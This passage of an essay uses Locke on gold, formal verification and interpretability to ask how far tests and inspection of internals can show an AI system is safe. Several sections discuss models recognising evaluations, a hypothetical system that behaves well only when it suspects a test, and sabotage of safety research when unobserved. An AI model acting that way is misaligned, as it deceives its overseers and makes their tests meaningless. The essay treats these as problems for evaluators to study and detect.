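Testers can make their tests more like real use. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Similarly, Souly and colleagues collected records of their own institute's staff using an AI coding assistant, and had a simulator recreate the same tasks. They showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

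The sabotage scenarios were less convincing, and models still found them more test-like than the real sessions. This may be unavoidable, because an AI system rarely gets a real opportunity to sabotage safety research, so the opportunity itself suggests a test. But Souly and colleagues point out that if the task itself arouses suspicion, it should do so in real use too. Suppose a system behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves on 1% of other inputs. If it suspects 40% of tests and 40% of real tasks, it will misbehave on 0.6% of each, and the test results will be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. The tests mislead only if it suspects them more often than real tasks.

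Testers can also check whether apparent recognition of a test explains a particular result. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared how 15 models' reasoning dealt with a hint about preferences when it came from the user and when it came through a software tool. The models seemed to recognise a test in 2.7% of the user cases and 0.9% of the tool cases, so recognition might have produced the difference in their reasoning. But the difference remained when the suspect cases were excluded, and in some models it grew.

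This check can miss cases in which a model recognised the test without saying so. In July 2026, Anthropic chose case studies of misbehaviour from transcripts in which the model had not said it was in a test, but called this precaution "far from enough". The following month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

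Finally, a system can recognise a test without acting differently because of it. A careful driver knows that the examiner is in the passenger seat and drives as she always does. cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and notes that Anthropic tells its models to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them. If a system really is invariant, the original calculation applies even if it recognises all 1,000 tests, and a clean record again reduces the odds of misalignment to 1 in 23,000.

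But testers need more evidence that a system behaves the same way when it is being tested than an instruction to be consistent. They can compare its behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in realistic ones, and both with records of real use. If the rates of misbehaviour agree, they have good reason to trust further tests of the same kind. They have less reason to trust tests of situations that have never arisen in real use, because they have no record to compare. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of their four models, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

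## Whether knowing the inner constitution restores certainty

A tester who suspects that a system behaves well only when watched may want to look inside it. Researchers who studied the software in Volkswagen's cars eventually found the instructions that detected an emissions test, and they learned more from those than they would have from another thousand clean tests. Locke had a similar hope for natural bodies. He thought that people depend on trials because they cannot see a thing's inner constitution, or real essence, and that someone who could see it might not need trials.

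### The watchmaker's foresight

In *Of the Extent of Human Knowledge*, Locke compares this person to a watchmaker, who can tell beforehand that a scrap of paper laid on the balance, the swinging wheel that keeps time, will stop the watch until someone removes it. Locke thought that anyone who knew the particles of hemlock and of a man this well could tell that hemlock would kill him, even if nobody had ever swallowed any. Aqua regia dissolves gold but not silver, and aqua fortis (nitric acid) dissolves silver but not gold. Locke says that with knowledge of the particles, this might be no harder to understand than why one key opens a lock and another does not.

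In *Of Universal Propositions*, Locke says that if we knew what constitution produces gold's qualities, and how it produces them, we could work out the properties of gold even if no gold existed, just as a geometer can study triangles without finding one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought God certainly has such knowledge and angels possibly do.

The watchmaker is a weaker example than the geometer, though, because his foresight combines a deduction with an induction about metal. Suppose a wheel with 60 teeth drives one with 10. As long as the teeth stay in mesh, it follows from arithmetic that the small wheel turns six times for each turn of the large one. But the watchmaker expects brass teeth to keep their shape under load because brass has done so before.

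### "That bare instance"

Locke says almost the opposite a few paragraphs before he compares gold to a triangle. Even if we knew the real constitutions of bodies, he writes, our knowledge would "reach with certainty no further than that bare instance", because we cannot conceive any connection between a body's secondary qualities and its primary ones. Primary qualities include size, shape, solidity and motion. Secondary qualities, such as colour and taste, are powers to produce sensations in us. Locke could imagine how one particle pushes another, but not why a particular arrangement of particles should look yellow rather than blue.

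One way to reconcile the two passages is to treat gold's qualities separately. Its yellowness is a secondary quality, so the pessimistic passage applies to it. Malleability is a change of shape that follows a blow, which is more like what happens in a watch. On this reading, someone who knew gold's structure could be certain that every lump with that structure would flatten, but not that it would look yellow.

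Malleability also depends on cohesion. A malleable lump flattens without breaking because its parts hold together while they move, and Locke thought nobody understood why the parts of any body hold together. Some writers had proposed that tiny hooks join them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the reply of Joseph Glanvill, an English philosopher of the time, that the parts of the hooks would also need something to hold them together. Others proposed the pressure of a surrounding fluid, but Locke asked what held the fluid together.

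Locke concluded that we can ascribe cohesion, and the rules by which bodies pass on motion, only to "the arbitrary will and good pleasure of the Wise Architect". If God could have chosen other rules, a person who saw every particle in a lump would still have to learn from experience what those particles do when someone hits the lump.

### Did God add powers to matter?

Locke told Stillingfleet that gravity proves God can give bodies powers beyond any we could derive from our idea of body. He called this "superadding" a power. Scholars disagree about what he meant, and the answer affects whether knowing a body's structure would ever be enough to predict what it does.

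Margaret Wilson thought that superadded powers do not flow from a body's real essence, and that God attached them to the body. If so, Locke was inconsistent, because he also wrote as if all of a body's properties flow from its real essence. Michael Ayers thought that all of them do, and that by calling some of them "superadded" Locke meant only that God took particular care over them when designing matter.

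In *Locke's Philosophy of Natural Science* (1994), Matthew Stuart rejects Ayers's reading. He argues that Locke thought knowledge of structure was necessary for a science of bodies but not sufficient, because the laws of nature could have been different and nobody can know them with universal certainty. Stuart points out that Locke never ruled out discovering the structure of particles with better microscopes. If structure were all we lacked, Locke would have had little reason to think a science of bodies was impossible.

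Jones (2010), in *Locke on Real Essences, Intelligibility, and Natural Kinds*, argues that Locke denied that the physics of his day could justify inferring similar sensible qualities from similar structure. This seems to conflict with a passage where Locke writes that two things with exactly the same real essence could no more differ in their properties than two circles could. But he was attacking the Scholastics there, and a structure might determine a body's properties even if no one could see how.

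Stuart's reading seems to fit both passages best, because on that reading Locke can hope to deduce effects from structure and laws together while denying that anyone can be certain of the laws. It also comes closest to what happened when scientists discovered the structure of gold.

### What makes gold malleable

Every gold atom has 79 protons in its nucleus. This is gold's atomic number, and it determines how many electrons the atom has and how they are arranged. In a piece of gold, the outermost electrons move through the whole metal and bind the atoms together without tying any atom to particular neighbours. The atoms stack in close-packed layers that can slide over one another.

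Each layer of atoms slides a little at a time. The metal contains flaws called dislocations, where a row of atoms is out of line, and a blow drives these flaws through the crystal. A person can move a heavy carpet in the same way, by pushing a wrinkle from one end to the other. Table salt splits instead, because its positively and negatively charged atoms alternate and a small slip brings like charges together.

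This account also explains why hammering hardens gold and reheating softens it. The blows create more dislocations, which tangle and block one another, and heat lets the atoms rearrange. An impurity of one part lead or bismuth in about two thousand can make gold brittle while leaving it yellow, heavy and fusible. These metals hardly dissolve in solid gold, so they collect at the boundaries between its crystals, where cracks then start.

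Someone reasoning from structure could easily go wrong about iridium. The metal is hard and tends to crack at room temperature, but its atoms stack in the same pattern as gold's and, like gold's, share their outer electrons. A person who knew only these similarities might expect iridium to be soft too. Metallurgists knew that it was brittle long before anyone could explain why.

Still, part of Locke's hope has come true. From gold's atomic number, 79, and the laws of quantum mechanics, physicists can calculate how gold atoms stack and how strongly the metal resists being squeezed, without using a sample. But Locke wanted knowledge that needed no observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nicholas Jolley's point that modern theories of matter do not meet this standard, because scientists accept them only after testing their predictions.

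Locke's complaint about colour has held up even better. Physicists can calculate that gold absorbs blue light and reflects most of the rest, but philosophers still argue about why that mixture of light looks the way yellow looks.

### Kripke and Putnam on the word "gold"

Locke thought it was useless to let "gold" stand for an unknown real essence, because then nobody could tell which lumps were gold. In the 1970s the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people do use the word in roughly this way. Speakers have certain samples in mind, and by "gold" they mean whatever has the same underlying nature as most of those samples, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, was therefore never gold, even when miners called it gold.

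Kripke imagined that gold's yellow colour was an illusion caused by something peculiar in the air around gold mines, and that the metal was really blue. If yellowness were part of the definition of gold, we would have to say that there is no gold. Kripke thought we would say that gold is blue. Putnam argued similarly that if a lump passed every test available to Archimedes but had a different composition from gold, Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, although he could not have found this out.

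On Kripke's view, if gold is the element with atomic number 79, nothing with a different atomic number could have been gold. It is then a necessary truth that gold has atomic number 79, though people learned this by experiment. Locke expected anyone who was certain of a necessary connection to perceive it by thinking about the ideas involved. Kripke distinguished whether something could have been otherwise from how people find it out. People can therefore be mistaken about a necessary truth or have only inductive evidence for it.

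This theory may be right about the word "gold", although people use the word more loosely than the theory suggests. An 18-carat ring is a quarter other metals by weight, and its owner still calls it gold. Even if the theory is exactly right, a tester can learn little from it about the next lump. She has to find out whether the lump consists of element 79, and the definition doesn't include how the lump will behave when she hits it.

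### What the tester still has to find out

With modern science, she can at least offer a deductively valid argument about an untested bar:

1. This bar is gold throughout, with too few impurities and too little previous hammering to make it brittle.
2. By the laws of nature, any such bar flattens under a hammer in normal conditions.
3. Conditions are normal.
4. So this bar will flatten.

The conclusion is certain if the premises are, but she has only inductive evidence for each of them.

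Forgers have shown how the first can fail. Tungsten is almost exactly as dense as gold, so some have drilled out gold bars and filled them with tungsten rods. The bar then has the right colour and very nearly the right weight. A common test uses X-rays to identify the elements present, but in gold it reaches only about a hundredth of a millimetre below the surface. Ultrasound reaches the middle and can detect the tungsten, because sound travels faster through it than through gold. Even so, the tester infers what is inside from an echo, relying on earlier trials that connected such echoes with such metals.

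The law in the second premise goes beyond the experiments that support it, so Hume's question about bread applies to it. Locke's difficulty about surrounding bodies applies to the third premise, since she might overlook a condition that matters. Mercury, for instance, soaks into gold and can make it brittle, so a bar stored beside a broken thermometer may crack.

She can still be very confident. Suppose she gives the first premise a 0.1% chance of being false, the third another 0.1%, and the law one in a million. The chance that at least one of them is false cannot be more than the sum of these, about 0.2%, so she can be at least about 99.8% confident that the bar will flatten. Checking the bar for tungsten and keeping it away from mercury would raise this figure more than further physics would, because the law accounts for almost none of the doubt.

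As Norton's licensing facts would lead us to expect, knowing the structure makes evidence from other lumps relevant to this one. She can also use that knowledge to work out which lumps to worry about, whereas a thousand successful hammerings would not have given her a reason to look for lead.

### Proofs about programs

A program seems closer to a triangle than to gold. People wrote it, they can read all of it, and what it does follows from its instructions. So they can sometimes use formal verification to prove that it will do what they want for every input, including inputs that nobody has tried.

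Here is a small example. To look up a name in a sorted list, a program can check the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. It finds the middle by adding the positions of the two ends, which we can call *low* and *high*, and halving the result. The programmer needs to be sure that the answer always lies between the ends:

1. Since *low* is no greater than *high*, the sum *low* + *high* is at least 2 × *low* and at most 2 × *high*.
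2. Halving all three, the middle is at least *low* and at most *high*.

The two-line proof covers infinitely many lists, which no amount of testing could do. Programmers trusted this method for decades, and textbooks included proofs that it was correct. Yet in 2006 Joshua Bloch, a software engineer, explained that the version supplied with the programming language Java had contained a bug for about nine years. Whole numbers go on for ever, but the ones this program used stop at 2,147,483,647. If the ends are at positions 1.2 billion and 1.6 billion, their sum exceeds that limit, the computer wraps round to a negative number, and the "middle" comes out at about minus 747 million. The proof was sound for ordinary arithmetic, but the computer's arithmetic was slightly different.

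Until recently, proofs about real software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use, and found bugs that no one had noticed for years. Claude worked on the compiled code, the form that the processor runs, so the proofs do not depend on the programmers' version having been translated correctly.

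Such proofs can show that a particular kind of bug is absent, which Dijkstra complained that testing could not do. They leave other questions open, including whether people proved the right thing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who used AI to translate some of the company's code into a formal language and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. They think this is an excellent way to find bugs. But a proof establishes only that a model of the code meets a specification, the formal statement of what the code should do. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the code.

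A specification can easily omit a requirement. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts lists and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

The hardware can fail too. Intel's Pentium would have got some divisions wrong even in a verified program. On some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the contents of the next row, and attackers have used this to break into computers whose software worked correctly.

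Finally, the program may run in circumstances its makers had ruled out. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software from Ariane 4. Engineers had reasoned that one measurement of sideways speed would never grow too large for the space allotted to it, and on Ariane 4's flight path they were right. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed much faster. On its first flight in 1996, the number overflowed, the guidance system shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

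The gold bar and the verified program therefore leave similar things to find out:

| What has to be true | Gold bar | Verified program |
|---|---|---|
| The thing matches its description | There is no tungsten inside | The computer is running the code that someone proved correct |
| The general rules hold | Metals go on behaving as they have | The processor carries out instructions as its manual describes |
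| Conditions are as expected | There has been no contact with mercury | Inputs stay within the range the proof assumes |
| The conclusion is the one people need | Flattening once is enough for the buyer | The specification covers everything users care about |

### What people can prove about neural networks

A trained neural network is also a program, and its developers have a complete list of its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. If the network is small and the range of inputs is narrow, they can use the weights to prove things about it.

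The usual method is to calculate limits on what the network can output. Take a tiny network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes *x* − *y*, another computes *y* − *x*, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The output is the sum of the two units. Each unit can produce anything from 0 to 1, which proves that the output is at most 2. This limit is higher than it needs to be, because the two units can never both be positive. We can find a lower one by considering the cases separately. If *x* is at least *y*, the second unit gives 0 and the output is *x* − *y*, which is at most 1. The same reasoning applies when *y* is larger, so the true limit is 1.

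Each unit of this kind may double the number of cases, so three hundred units could give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification programs avoid most of them by using rough limits and splitting into cases only where those limits are not good enough.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a method of this sort on an experimental system for preventing collisions between aircraft. The system consisted of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 units. They proved that when another aircraft is straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and approaching, 42 of the networks never output the advice that there is no conflict. The proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in that range, whereas testing could cover only some of them.

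Researchers have since extended such proofs to image classifiers with millions of weights, but mostly for very small changes to particular pictures. A standard benchmark uses photographs 32 pixels square, with colour values from 0 to 255. By 2025, using networks trained to make verification easier, researchers could prove for a little under two thirds of the test photographs that the network would answer correctly however the colour values were changed, as long as none changed by more than 2. For changes of up to 8, they could prove this for a little over a third. Most people would struggle to see a change of either size. The proofs do not cover a new photograph of the same object from another angle.

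One method for larger classifiers combines proof with sampling. The tester adds random noise to a picture, perhaps 100,000 times, and takes the network's most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees with, say, 99.9% confidence that small changes to the picture would not alter the result. This confidence is better justified than most estimates from passed tests, because the tester generated the noise herself and so knows that the samples are independent.

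Leading language models are vastly bigger than any of these networks, which is part of the problem. There is also no statement to prove, because nobody has written an exact mathematical definition of a harmful answer or of the requests that people will send.

### Having every weight

Researchers who have all of a network's weights know its constitution more completely than anyone knows that of a gold bar. Yet in late 2025 *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of Anthropic's interpretability researchers, still carried the remark about large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally." Interpretability is the attempt to explain what goes on inside such systems.

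Locke described this kind of ignorance. He thought people could be ignorant because they lack ideas of things, because they can't discover how their ideas are connected, or because they haven't traced connections they could discover. He gave mathematics as an example of the third. Someone can understand every axiom of geometry and not know a theorem that follows from them. Similarly, a network's output for a given input follows from its weights by arithmetic, so anyone with a big enough computer can find the output by running the network. But running it only tests one more input. To say something about all inputs, researchers need a shorter description of what the arithmetic accomplishes.

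Researchers once hoped to read a neural network's weights as they would read a program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this is hard. Networks represent more concepts than they have units, so each unit helps represent several. Researchers call this superposition.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose a network stores three concepts, "cat", "tax" and "rain", using only two numbers. It can give each concept its own direction on a flat surface, with 120 degrees between any two:

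| Concept present | The two stored numbers | Reading for "cat" | Reading for "tax" | Reading for "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tax | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tax and rain | −1, 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When only one concept is present, the network can ignore the negative readings and get the right answer. When tax and rain occur together, each reads at half strength. This causes little error if they rarely occur together. But a researcher who looks at the numbers will find a link between cats and tax that exists only because the network had too little room.

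Two parts of a network that are never active together can have a strong connection between them, which misleads anyone trying to work out what the network does. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. In one of Anthropic's models, many connections went unused across millions of words and word fragments. To study this more easily, they trained a single-layer network and measured how much each connection affected its output and whether it helped.

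If researchers decide that a connection does nothing because it did nothing on the text they tried, they are using induction to reason from tested text to untested text. An unusual request might activate both ends of the connection at once. Researchers can know the weights with certainty, but an explanation that ignores some of them is only as reliable as the sample used to justify ignoring them.

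### Partial tools

The two best-known industrial teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's researchers had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems where they could measure progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported the change with an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic studied whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested, simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than complex methods.

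Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is that developers need to find out why models have misbehaved, and the answer often depends on what a model was representing internally at the time.

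Tools that translate internal activity into words have turned out to be more practical than a full explanation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The original version averaged over many texts, some so noisy that they spoiled the average. The new one sorts the model's internal states into groups and mostly discards those that give poor readings, so it reveals the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. Lindsey reports that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

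An imperfect tool can still help where further tests cannot. The tester discussed earlier could not get the probability of misalignment below about 9%, because she saw a 10% chance that a misaligned system would recognise every test. Suppose she now has a tool that detects such a system four times out of five and never flags an aligned one. A misaligned system would then have a 2% chance of passing both the tests and the tool, so if the tool finds nothing, the probability of misalignment falls to about 2%.

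However, the figure of four out of five is an estimate, which researchers usually make by training models to hide something and counting how often the tool finds it. This doesn't establish whether the tool would do as well on a model that had learned to hide something by itself, which is an untested case.
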